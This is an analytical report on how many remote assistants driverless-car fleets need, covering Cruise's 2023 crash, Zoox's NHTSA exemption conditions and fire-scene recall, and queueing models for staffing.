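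A commenter on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter argued that the number of staff per vehicle matters less than whether it is falling. By that measure, Cruise's record looks poor. GM Authority (2022) reported in September 2022 that Cruise's cars relied on humans for less than 1 percent of driving time. Fourteen months later, Vogt put the figure at 2 to 4 percent. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and Cruise may have been sending its cars into harder traffic by then, so this is weak evidence that the software got worse. But the figures do show that the need for help does not automatically shrink as a fleet grows.

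In 2022 Vogt did not seem to want that number to reach zero. When an interviewer asked whether Cruise could ever remove the humans, he replied "Why?" and said customers had peace of mind knowing someone was always there to help.

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to the federal road safety agency NHTSA, was more worried about how the job affects people. She told CNBC that staff on watch in other fields had failed, citing an air traffic controller who may have fallen asleep. Cruise's advisors were probably too busy to fall asleep. With 15 to 20 cars each calling every 27 minutes, an advisor would get a call every 80 to 110 seconds, or 270 to 360 calls in an eight-hour shift. If most of those calls ask whether to proceed and the answer is almost always yes, an advisor is more likely to fail by approving a dangerous request out of habit.

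### The stalls of August 2023

Several Cruise cars stalled on San Francisco streets in August 2023, and the company blamed wireless congestion. If that explanation is right, hiring more advisors would not have helped, because the cars could not reach them. The three-second answering time may also exclude such failures, since a car that cannot connect may never open a session.

The staffing ratio also depends on cars needing help at different times. A congested network affects every car in the area at once, and they may all request help when the connection returns. One advisor can easily handle 15 to 20 cars when each requests help twice an hour. But if 15 cars request help in the same minute, the advisor would be busy for 8 to 16 minutes at Cruise's average session length, and the last car in line would block its street for most of that time.

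### What advisors saw and did in the crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 PM on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian near Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for an instant, then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath. Cummings wanted to know whether the car had notified a human and, if so, what that person had done. When CNBC asked Cruise in November whether the crash had triggered a call to remote assistance, the company declined to say.

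Exponent's timeline, in Cruise's filing, counts the seconds from the moment the car hit the pedestrian:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.25 s | The car starts to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 s | It hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop that lasts less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | It detects a mismatch in its wheel speeds and starts an immediate stop |
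| 8.8 s | It comes to rest |

The car moved again because its software misjudged the collision. Only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the laser sensors just before the impact, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision, but it was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was wrong on its map, so it drove on to find a better place to stop.

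According to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car also sent a low-resolution, three-second video with sound to the remote assistance center in Arizona. Fortune (2024) reports that by the time the video reached the advisors' screens, the car had begun to pull over.

Accounts differ on whether an advisor was connected while the car dragged the pedestrian. Luu notes that Gil West, Cruise's chief operating officer, wrote to colleagues the next morning that the car had moved "before RA connection". But Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, had spotted the movement in the recording of the first remote assistance session. According to Cruise's filing, the DMV asked on 16 October whether remote assistance was connected when the car moved forward. Cruise said yes, adding that the car had moved on its own and that advisors gave their first input after its final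 stop. Most likely, the connection opened while the car was moving and nobody had time to act before it stopped.

One document, Cruise's notes for a meeting with NHTSA, suggests a larger role for the advisors. Staff planned to explain that remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision, which called for pulling over. Exponent attributes that judgment to the software, and the timing supports its account. The car started moving again 1.83 seconds after the impact, before a three-second video of the aftermath could have finished recording.

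A faster answer would not have changed much. Exponent puts the reaction time of a driver who meets an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds. If an advisor had answered in Cruise's three seconds and had a button to stop a moving car, they would have pressed it 5 to 6 seconds after the impact, about when the car started to stop by itself. This estimate excludes network delay and the time needed to understand blurry video. More advisors would not have helped either, because even an advisor with no other cars to monitor would have needed the same time to answer and react. Exponent concluded that an alert driver at the wheel would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking.

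Advisors were useful once the car had stopped. By 9:37 PM, one was talking through the car to the emergency crews, who said several times to disable the car and make sure it didn't move. Wood told NHTSA the next day that remote assistance could detect that a pedestrian was trapped. The car's left side camera showed her legs throughout, although the software never classified or tracked them. Advisors could therefore have seen her, but the footage doesn't show whether they did.

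There is little evidence of what the advisors saw. When Cruise interviewed its remote assistance team in October, one advisor described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps. Another said the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two advisors only after mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The law firm was also examining what Cruise told regulators, rather than whether Cruise's remote operation was safe. Exponent did examine the car's behavior, but the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford notes that much of Exponent's analysis is redacted (Stanford CIS, 2024).

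The rest of the company did not learn for hours what the advisors' system had recorded. The 14-second video that Cruise staff relied on that night ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Wood worked out what had happened from the remote assistance data and told colleagues at 3:45 AM, more than six hours after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found nobody who had opened the data before him. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, but the photos did not enter the company's database until 2:23 AM. Cruise then failed to point out the dragging in its first briefings to regulators. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

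In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the update would have kept the car stationary after the 2 October collision. This was a better remedy than adding advisors, because a car that stays still after hitting someone gives an advisor time to check the cameras before it moves again.

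## Zoox in 2025 and 2026: assistants who must also stay attentive

In August 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to run its cars on the condition that a trained remote assistant be attentive at all times and ready to stop any of them. Seven months later Zoox told Senator Markey that its assistants are not "in the loop" until a car requests help. How many cars one assistant can look after depends on what being attentive requires before a car requests help.

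NHTSA could impose such a condition because Zoox needed an exemption from federal safety standards, and the agency could attach terms to it. Parts of those standards still assume a human driver, and Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Companies that fit sensors and software to conventional cars, as Waymo does, keep the human controls and don't need an exemption.

### What tacticians see and suggest

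Zoox calls its remote assistance operation TeleGuidance. Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, described the tactician's job in his letter to Markey of 3 March 2026. The tactician's screen shows what the ADS sees, hears and plans to do next. When the car requests help, the tactician might assess the scene or suggest a path. In the safety case it published in August, Zoox (2026) adds that tacticians may approve the car's route or suggest an alternative. The ADS then decides whether and how to follow the guidance.

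Zoox's cars also have a separate collision checker, which uses its own perception software to judge whether the planned path is safe and can intervene if it is not. A tactician's bad suggestion would have to get past two checks, though the same smoke or glare could mislead both. Nalevanko argues that the car would not act on guidance that conflicts with its surroundings, even if the tactician is looking at stale video, and concludes that tacticians don't have to respond in real time to avoid a collision.

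All the tacticians work in the United States, in more than one center. They must have a driver's license and undergo a driving record check and a drug screening, and they get extra training when Zoox changes their tools or expands its service area. Supervisors monitor their work in real time. Markey also asked how many remote staff work at each location and how long their shifts are, but Nalevanko gave neither figure.

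### On call or on watch?

In the sentence just before his remark about the loop, Nalevanko writes that TeleGuidance "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet". The two statements are compatible if monitoring means keeping an eye on a map that shows each car's location and whether it has a fault. If it means watching each car's video, the tacticians are in the loop all the time. Nalevanko does not say which he means.

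The exemption letter of 4 August 2025 suggests a more active role. In it, NHTSA (2025) summarizes Zoox's application as promising that tacticians would monitor the operation to keep passengers and vehicles safe. Condition 7 requires a trained assistant on duty who is at all times "attentive and prepared to initiate each Vehicle to stop, remain stopped, or pull over".

The duty to stay attentive goes beyond answering requests, since an assistant may need to stop a car that has noticed nothing wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with the industry consortium's view that nobody expects a remote assistant to notice a danger and step in. The condition was still in force when Nalevanko wrote to Markey. He mentioned the exemption, said that Zoox follows its policies, and pointed to its training and reporting requirements, but did not mention the duty to be attentive.

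On one reading, he had no need to mention it. Some situations that require stopping a car last longer than a few seconds. The police may phone to say that they are closing a street, or a passenger may fall ill and call for help. In both cases, a tactician who hasn't been watching the car can still stop it, as long as someone alerts them. But the condition doesn't limit the duty to such cases, and "attentive" would be an odd word for someone who only has to answer calls.

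### How the duty limits the ratio

The condition does not set a number of cars per assistant. Taken literally, it would allow one attentive person on duty to cover the whole fleet. In practice, the limit is how many cars one person can stay attentive to.

If being attentive means sitting at the desk, ready for an alarm or a call, Zoox could run about as many cars per person as Waymo does, but somebody would always have to be free. A tactician absorbed in one car's problem for 45 seconds is hardly ready to stop the others, so Zoox would need a second person on duty even on a quiet night.

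If staying attentive means watching the cars, the limit on how many one tactician can cover is tight. Suppose a tactician looks at each car's cameras for two seconds before moving to the next, while the cars drive at 25 mph, the speed limit NHTSA set for Zoox in San Francisco.

| Cars per tactician | Time between looks at the same car | Distance the car covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 seconds | about 370 feet |
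| 10 | 20 seconds | about 730 feet |
| 25 | 50 seconds | about 1,830 feet |
| 50 | 100 seconds | about 3,670 feet |

The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 came to rest 8.8 seconds after it hit her. A tactician who had to look at every car at least once in that time could watch no more than four, and would still need time to understand what they saw and react. Few companies could pay for that level of staffing, which would take 13 people to watch 50 cars. Waymo has about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty.

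Software could raise the number by flagging cars that need a look, but only for the kinds of trouble it recognizes. Zoox may use both flags and spot checks, but it has not described such a system.

No ratio of cars to assistants is public for Zoox. NHTSA blacked out all of Condition 8 and part of Condition 6, which covers remote driving. According to a note at the end of the letter, the redactions include limits on the "specific operational parameters for remote operations", for which confidential treatment had been requested. A maximum number of cars per assistant would fit that description, so the letter may contain one. Markey also asked for the ratio, but Nalevanko's three-page reply does not include it.

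### Fifty cars, and a report on every unplanned answer

The exemption followed a dispute over whether Zoox needed one. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the car in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards, but requested the exemption to settle the matter. It planned to carry invited riders in Foster City, San Francisco and the Las Vegas area, and later in Austin and Miami. NHTSA agreed to a one-year demonstration and barred Zoox from keeping fares.

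At first, Zoox could operate no more than 50 of the cars at once. To lift that limit, it had to report on a full month of driving, supply certain metrics for August (NHTSA redacted their names), and meet with the agency. It also had to "reasonably" consider the agency's feedback, but the condition did not require NHTSA's approval. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2025) had separately limited Zoox's fleet in the state to 65 vehicles under a temporary permit for free rides.

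Under the cap, a single attentive person could have had to cover at most 50 cars. The cap also gave the agency a month of data before that number could rise.

Every month, Zoox had to report each "unplanned input" by a person. NHTSA defined this term to include any confirmation, assistance or guidance from a remote assistant at a time or place not planned before the trip. Each entry had to include the time, the location and the car's speed just before the event, with start and end times where applicable. Zoox also had to report the miles each car drove that month.

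With those two reports, NHTSA could divide the number of inputs by the miles driven to calculate how often Zoox's cars need human help. All seven companies had declined to tell Markey this rate for their own cars. In a hypothetical month, if 100 cars drove 200,000 miles and Zoox reported 10,000 inputs, the rate would be one every 20 miles. If each input lasted 45 seconds, the tacticians would have spent 125 hours that month helping cars. The agency could also see which hours were busiest. The exemption did not oblige Zoox or NHTSA to publish the real numbers.

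This is a better count than Waymo's requests or Cruise's sessions, many of which ended before anyone had looked, but it may still be too low. If Zoox arranged in advance for a tactician to confirm every crossing of one difficult junction, those confirmations would arguably be planned, and the company would not have to list them.

Zoox also had to notify NHTSA within five business days if a car stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. If a tactician's answer counts as outside help, these notices would reveal staff shortages as well as software faults, because they would include cars that waited in a lane for more than two minutes for an answer. Zoox also had to list every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds in its monthly reports, which would help the agency tell whether a slow tactician or a bad network caused a delay.

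The exemption also required Zoox to have field workers available at any time to go to any car and move it to safety. Because the car has no steering wheel, these workers drive it remotely, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation." NHTSA allowed this only for recovery, repositioning and other short jobs. Nalevanko's statement that tacticians never drive the cars remotely may therefore be true, but other Zoox staff do.

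### Taking cars off the road when tacticians are busy

Nalevanko writes that Zoox tracks how busy its tacticians are across all its centers in real time. When they are stretched, it will reduce the number of robotaxis available, bring in more tacticians or transfer sessions to another center. Adding staff and transferring work are ordinary call-center practice, but reducing the number of cars is more unusual because it lowers the demand for help.

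In a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, each car needs 45 seconds of help twice an hour. Together they keep 2.5 tacticians busy on average, so five on duty would spend half their time in sessions. If a street festival doubles the number of requests, all five are busy without a break, and even small bunches of requests leave cars waiting in a growing line. If Zoox then withdraws 40 cars, the remaining 60 need three tacticians' time, and the other two can clear the line.

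Withdrawing cars takes time, though, because a car with passengers has to finish its trip first. If trips last 15 minutes and started at random moments, only half will have ended after seven and a half minutes. The empty cars then have to drive somewhere to park, and may request help on the way. Withdrawal therefore works well when the load builds up over an hour, as on a wet Friday evening, but it would do little in the first minutes of an event that makes most of the fleet request help at once.

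The duty to stay attentive should make Zoox withdraw cars earlier than a company that only answers requests would. A tactician who spends 80 percent of a shift in sessions has 20 percent left for all the other cars. That may be enough to answer the next request fairly soon, but it isn't enough to be attentive "at all times". Nalevanko doesn't say at what threshold Zoox starts to withdraw cars or how often it has done so.

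When he wrote, withdrawing a car cost Zoox no fares, because the exemption did not allow it to charge any. AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption* reports that Zoox announced its first paid rides for 10 August 2026. Since then, Zoox loses fares when it withdraws a car there, probably at the hours when most people want a ride. The practice will be more convincing evidence of caution if Zoox can show that it has not changed its threshold.

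### Counting tactician error as a crash risk

Zoox published its safety case framework in the same week. The company uses it to estimate how many miles the fleet would drive per collision, injury and death, and compares the results with the figures for human drivers on similar roads. The estimate combines risks from the driving software, the vehicle and operations. Operational risks include tacticians' mistakes and failures of their tools. Before any safety-related change to software, hardware or operating procedures, Zoox updates the estimate and checks that it still meets the target.

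Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of the work, told Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that "we add all the risk up". Zoox has not published its formula, but the rates of separate kinds of accident add in a simple way. If *M* is the number of miles per collision from each source, then

$$\frac{1}{M_{\text{total}}} = \frac{1}{M_{\text{software}}} + \frac{1}{M_{\text{vehicle}}} + \frac{1}{M_{\text{operations}}}$$

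Suppose the software would cause one collision every million miles, and the vehicle one every 10 million. Suppose tacticians give one answer every 20 miles, one answer in 1,000 is wrong, and one wrong answer in 250 leads to a collision. Operations would then cause one collision every 5 million miles. Together, the three rates come to 1.3 collisions per million miles, or one about every 770,000 miles. If tired tacticians gave wrong answers twice as often, there would be one about every 670,000 miles. The company could then compare the cost of another tactician on each shift with the crashes it would avoid.

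Zoox takes an important step by counting a wrong answer from its tacticians as a possible cause of a crash, although the industry's best practice treats remote assistance as not safety-critical. Zoox also analyzes what could go wrong in the tacticians' work, designs their screens around those cases, and uses the same cases to train and test staff. Koopman would have little reason to object to the principle.

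Outsiders can't check the result of Zoox's safety assessment. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox doesn't define how much safer than a human driver its cars have to be or disclose its current figure. Zoox also gives no error rate for tacticians. Axios notes that the framework rests on the company's own assumptions and is not an independent certification. Zoox's description of the operations risk mentions human error and faulty tools but not slow answers, although a car that waits in a lane for a busy tactician is also a hazard.

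### The fire scene of 20 June 2026

An incident that June tested the duty to stay attentive more directly. An empty Zoox car in Las Vegas encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene not yet marked with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted, the car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under a tactician's guidance, and first responders placed cones across two of the three through-lanes. Zoox found no injuries.

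The software had not recognized the smoke for what it was, so nothing prompted the car to request help beforehand. Koopman had warned about this problem. A tactician watching the cameras might have seen the smoke and stopped the car, and the exemption required somebody to be ready to do so. Zoox's chronology mentions a tactician only after the car has stopped. It doesn't record whether anyone was watching or tried to intervene, or how long the smoke was visible before the car reached it. The tactician's help afterwards seems to have been useful, as the Cruise advisors' help was after their car stopped.

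The exemption also barred the cars from operating in heavy smoke. NHTSA allowed temporary deviations when a car had to react safely to unexpected conditions, so Zoox didn't necessarily break the rule. Zoox reported the event on 25 June, the fourth business day after it happened.

Zoox filed a recall with NHTSA on 8 July for all 105 vehicles running the software, which had been on the road since 23 April. In the meantime it strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July it released a software update that improved smoke detection, so no car had to go to a workshop. The company said it had found no other event of this kind. The Next Web counted this as Zoox's fourth software recall in roughly 13 months.

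All 105 cars ran the same software, so they all had the same blind spot. More tacticians would have helped only if they had been watching, and a tactician watching a hundred cars would probably have missed the problem. Teaching the software to recognize smoke was cheaper than adding tacticians, but that kind of fix works only for faults somebody has already discovered.

### What replaced the exemption

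The demonstration exemption expired on 4 August 2026. A new exemption took effect on 31 July 2026 and runs until 31 July 2028. NHTSA (2026) allows Zoox to deploy the car commercially, subject to an "enhanced oversight condition" under which the agency will issue Operational Authorizations that it can update and widen as the technology matures. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. The company's remote operators must work in the United States, and it must publish maps of where the cars run and file additional reports on crashes and inappropriate stops.

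Zoox had built its existing fleet before NHTSA granted the new exemption, so the exemption was of little use for those cars without a rule change. NHTSA announced an interim rule that lets its administrator extend an exemption to vehicles built before it was granted, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

It is unclear whether the duty to be attentive survived. NHTSA's summary of the grant and the press reports mention neither the duty nor its removal, but they cover only some of the terms, so the duty could remain in the detailed conditions or in the Operational Authorization. NHTSA had said in March, in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), that it might change operational terms by letter and would make such letters public. Publishing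 them would improve on 2025 only if the agency redacts less.

The number of cars each tactician handles matters more as the fleet grows. Singh's *Zoox vs Tesla* reports that Zoox had about 100 vehicles in August and a factory that could build about 10,000 a year. The company has since expanded to Santa Monica, where it began offering rides to employees and their friends and families on 19 November, according to Canyon News' *Zoox Launches First Robotaxi Rides In Santa Monica*. With 100 cars on the road, one tactician for every 10 would mean 10 people on duty at a time, while a ratio like Waymo's would mean two or three. With 5,000 cars, the same ratios would mean 500 people and about 116.

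## Calculating how many staff a fleet needs

If cars ask for help independently of one another, a company that doubles its fleet can answer just as quickly with less than twice as many assistants. The formulas for calculating this come from work on telephone exchanges, and the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published the basic ones in 1917. The estimates of 500 or 116 tacticians for 5,000 Zoox cars don't account for this saving in staff because they multiply the size of the fleet by a fixed ratio.

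### Offered load and the chance of waiting

The offered load equals the request rate multiplied by the average session length. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars on the road, each car is in session 3 percent of the time, and sessions average 45 seconds. Each car then starts a session every 25 minutes on average, so the fleet starts 240 an hour. Those sessions add up to three hours of work per hour, so the offered load is 3.

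Three assistants could do this work only if requests arrived at even intervals. But several requests may arrive in one minute and none in the next, and assistants cannot use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. With three assistants, the queue would keep growing. Utilization, the share of time that assistants spend in sessions, is the offered load divided by the number of assistants on duty, so with six assistants it is 50 percent.

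Erlang's formula for waiting, which engineers call Erlang C, gives the probability that a request finds every assistant busy. If *a* is the offered load and *c* the number of assistants, then

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{T}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \frac{a^k}{k!} + T}, \qquad T = \frac{a^c}{c!} \cdot \frac{c}{c-a}$$

Each term in the sum is the relative likelihood that exactly *k* assistants are busy, and *T* is the relative likelihood that all of them are busy. With a load of 3 and six assistants, the sum is 18.4 and *T* is 2.025, so the probability that all six are busy is 2.025 ÷ 20.425, or 9.9 percent.

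Many of those waits are short. If *S* is the average session length, the probability of waiting longer than *t* is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = P_{\text{wait}} \cdot e^{-(c-a)t/S}$$

Cars that have to wait at all wait *S* ÷ (*c* − *a*) on average, which is 15 seconds here.

The formulas hold only if requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Session lengths must also follow an exponential distribution, with many short sessions and a few long ones, which is roughly what Cruise described. Any assistant must be able to take any request, and every request must stay open until an assistant answers it. In practice, the driving software often resolves the problem while the car waits, so real waits on an ordinary day are probably shorter than the formulas predict. When one event stops several cars, the requests are not independent, and waits are longer than predicted.

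### Three fleets, and Cruise's 98 percent

Three hypothetical fleets with 45-second sessions show how sensitive the result is:

| | 100 cars, 6 assistants | 400 cars, 24 assistants | 400 cars, 20 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time each car is in session | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Offered load | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| Cars per assistant | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Utilization | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Requests that wait | 9.9% | 0.16% | 26% |
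| Requests that wait over 3 seconds | 8.1% | 0.07% | 20% |
| Average wait, if there is one | 15 s | 4 s | 11 s |

The first two fleets have the same ratio of cars to assistants, but one request in ten waits in the small fleet, compared with about one in 600 in the large one. The second large fleet has a third more load and a sixth fewer staff than the first, and the share of its requests that wait is about 160 times as high. The fleet with 20 assistants would receive 1,280 requests an hour, about 250 of which would wait longer than three seconds. Adding five assistants would cut that to about 18.

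Cruise claimed to do much better than that, answering more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds, according to a CNBC report quoted on the technology news site Slashdot. Only the fleet with 24 assistants would reach that figure.

The formula also shows which of Cruise's disclosed figures can be true together. This example assumes 200 cars on the road and sessions averaging 45 seconds. With one advisor for every 20 cars, the answering claim holds only if cars spent no more than about 2.4 percent of their time in sessions. With one for every 15, the limit is about 3.5 percent. At 4 percent, the top of the range that Cruise's chief executive gave, the company would have needed 15 advisors, or one for every 13 cars, which is more than it said it had. The claims are therefore compatible if the true share was in the lower part of the range, in which case advisors would have spent at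 most about half of their shifts in sessions.

### Why a larger pool needs fewer people per car

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, give a simple approximation that queueing specialists call square-root staffing:

$$c \approx a + x\sqrt{a}$$

A company needs enough assistants to carry the average load, meaning the average number of cars that need help at once, plus a reserve for random peaks. The reserve is *x* times the square root of the load, where *x* depends on how rarely requests may wait. The reserve grows more slowly than the load because random peaks in one part of a large fleet tend to coincide with lulls in another. At a load of 3, the number of cars that need help typically varies by about 1.7 either way, more than half the load. At a load of 48, it varies by about 7, a seventh of the load.

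If each car is in session 3 percent of the time and no more than about 10 percent of requests may wait, exact Erlang C calculations give these numbers:

| Cars on the road | Offered load | Assistants needed | Reserve | Cars per assistant | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 50% |
| 400 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 22 | 67% |
| 1,600 | 48 | 59 | 11 | 27 | 81% |

A fleet of 5,000 cars would need about 170 assistants to meet the same standard, compared with 300 if it kept the small fleet's ratio. A rising ratio of cars to assistants is therefore weak evidence that the software has improved. A company could go from 17 to 27 cars per assistant through growth alone, even if each car asked for help as often as before.

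Small fleets pay staff for a lot of idle time. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a study with experts, includes the argument that remote operation is economical only if staff use their waiting time for other tasks. Waymo's agents already do some of this by checking whether cars are clean. But assistants can respond quickly only if they can drop the other task at once.

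A large pool of assistants copes better with independent requests and so needs fewer people per vehicle, but this leaves it less in reserve, relative to its size, when the whole fleet needs help for the same reason. In the table, the load could double in the smallest fleet before it matched the number of assistants, but could rise by only 23 percent in the largest. Beyond that point Erlang C no longer applies, because the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

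### What splitting the pool costs

These savings are possible only if any free assistant can take any request. If a company splits the 18 assistants in the 400-car example into two groups of nine, each serving 200 cars in its own city, the share of requests that wait rises from 7.6 to about 20 percent. If it splits the fleet among four cities and keeps the 10 percent standard, it needs six assistants in each, or 24 in all.

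Splitting by certificate can be worse because the specialist group is usually small. Suppose a sixth of the same work requires a special certificate and three of the 18 assistants hold it. If those three take only special requests, 44 percent of the special requests wait, compared with about 10 percent of the ordinary ones. The company can reduce the waiting by letting specialists take ordinary requests when they are free, though a specialist may then be busy with an ordinary request when a special one arrives. It can also certify more people, which raises training costs.

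Agents in a larger pool can spend more of their time in sessions and still meet the same response-time standard. To answer 98 percent of requests within three seconds, a pool of ten can be in sessions for at most 48 percent of the time, while a pool of 70 could be in sessions for 80 percent. But Waymo's 70 agents form at least two overlapping pools, because its Event Response Team is certified separately. Outsiders can't calculate how long Waymo's cars wait without knowing how many agents hold each certificate.

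Companies could in theory share a pool of remote assistants. Hampshire and colleagues propose a national system modeled on air traffic control, in which centers hand vehicles over as they cross regions. They expect that separate company centers would employ more people in total because they couldn't support one another's cars. A shared system would need common standards for the cars' requests, and a failure in it would affect several fleets at once.

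### When cars call together

Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a tree that has fallen across a road. The first car to reach it may ask for help, and so may the cars close behind. Requests then arrive in clusters, so the fleet needs more spare assistants for the same average load.

The study measures how much requests for help cluster using peakedness, the variance of the number of cars needing help divided by its mean. Independent requests have a peakedness of 1. The researchers estimated peak-hour staffing for 52 American metropolitan areas, assuming that 10 percent of vehicles are driverless, that each driverless vehicle needs help once every 11,000 miles, and that each case takes ten minutes. If requests are independent, New York needs 102 remote drivers and Buffalo needs 12. At a peakedness of 4, New York needs 122 and Buffalo needs 18, so clustering adds 20 percent to the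 larger pool and 50 percent to the smaller one.

The absolute numbers are probably too high for those assumptions, because they include about 17,000 requests nationwide in the busiest hour, a third of what the same inputs give for a whole day. The effect of clustering is easier to trust because it follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend much on how often cars need help.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied the extreme case, in which a single event sends many tasks to the center at once. They had in mind a design they call look-ahead assistance. When a car predicts trouble, it sends its data to the center, software simulates many ways the scene could develop, and a different person responds to each. The car then uses the response that fits what actually happens. A single request may occupy hundreds of people for a minute.

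In one study, the number of staff needed grew more slowly than the number of requests but in exact proportion to the number of tasks per request. Los Angeles has about twice the annual mileage of Minneapolis and needs 1.8 times the staff, but doubling the tasks per request doubles the staff in either city. The study also simulated a New York taxi fleet with one request every 5,205 miles, one-minute tasks and a one-in-1,000 chance of running out of operators. Once the fleet reached 1,000 cars, it needed no more than one operator per car, even with 500 tasks per request.

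Their formulas also apply to ordinary remote assistance, where groups form because cars meet the same obstacle. If cars always call in groups of *n*, the square-root rule becomes roughly

$$c \approx a + x\sqrt{\frac{a(n+1)}{2}}$$

The 400-car fleet with a load of 12 needed 18 assistants, including a reserve of six, when requests came singly. If the same requests came in groups of seven, the reserve would double to 12 and the total would rise to 24. Groups of seven have a peakedness of 4, the most clustered case that Hampshire and colleagues considered. Daw and colleagues warn that this kind of approximation becomes unreliable when requests are rare, and that a manager who treats groups as extra single requests will always hire too few people.

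### The inputs matter more than the formula

Both studies took their request rates from California's disengagement reports for 2018. A disengagement happens when a test car's automated driving stops and a human takes over. Cruise reported one every 5,205 miles that year. In 2023 it reported a remote assistance session every four to five miles, about a thousand times as often. Sessions are more frequent because a car can request advice while its automated driving stays on.

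Hampshire and colleagues' ten-minute cases make up for only a small part of this. Ten minutes every 11,000 miles is about 0.05 seconds of help per mile, while Cruise's figures suggest 7 to 14 seconds at 10 mph. Their best-known result is that one remote driver could replace 14,840 ordinary motorists, each driving the American average of 13,476 miles a year. With Cruise's workload, the figure would be closer to 60 to 115.

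*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* reports an estimate by Goodall, based on queueing theory, that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. He assumed, based on Waymo's 2018 disengagements, that each vehicle needs five minutes of help every 397 hours, so a car would be in session about 0.02 percent of the time. If cars were instead in session 2 to 4 percent of the time, as at Cruise, the 101 billion hours Americans drive each year would require one to two million full-time operators, without allowing for idle time.

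A company could still get a good answer from the queueing models by using the true request rate and session length from its own logs, but outsiders can't, because companies withhold those figures.

### How many cars one person can follow

Robotics researchers have approached the same problem from the side of the human operator. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively:

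$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect tolerance} + \text{interaction effort}}{\text{interaction effort}}$$

Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person spends on the robot each time they attend to it. A car that drives for 24 minutes and 15 seconds between 45-second sessions has a fan-out of 33, meaning one person could in theory handle 33 such cars.

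That number is a maximum, because it assumes the assistant is never idle. The number of cars per assistant is the fan-out multiplied by utilization, so at 50 percent utilization it is 17, as in the 100-car fleet. A company can use the Erlang C formula to calculate how far below the maximum it has to stay to answer promptly.

The calculated limit on cars per assistant may be too high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested a new model against the two most common ones and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can handle. The new model separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the human thinks it can. Olsen and Goodrich had earlier seen users step in before the robot detected a problem, for instance when it was wandering into a dead end. Remote assistants who act only when asked don't step in early, so a car goes without help until it requests it. If the car keeps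 driving when it needs help, the time between sessions overstates its neglect tolerance.

Interaction effort has four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do, and giving the instruction. Software can do the first part. Waymo's system assigns each request, and *FleetAgent* (2026) describes a tool that ranks the vehicles most likely to need an operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a poor ranking can be worse than helping robots in turn, because it may keep sending the operator to a robot that nobody can help. They think understanding the new situation after each switch is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.

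Experiments suggest that understanding a traffic scene takes longer than the quickest sessions last. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter in which people watched traffic videos of different lengths. Their accuracy in reconstructing the layout of the traffic leveled off at 7 to 12 seconds of video, while their judgments of relative speed kept improving up to 20 seconds. Spotting hazards that are not yet obvious takes about 8 seconds. An assistant who confirms within five seconds that a car may proceed has probably not understood the whole scene. That may be fine for deciding whether an object is an empty bag, but it is riskier for deciding whether the car may enter the oncoming lane.

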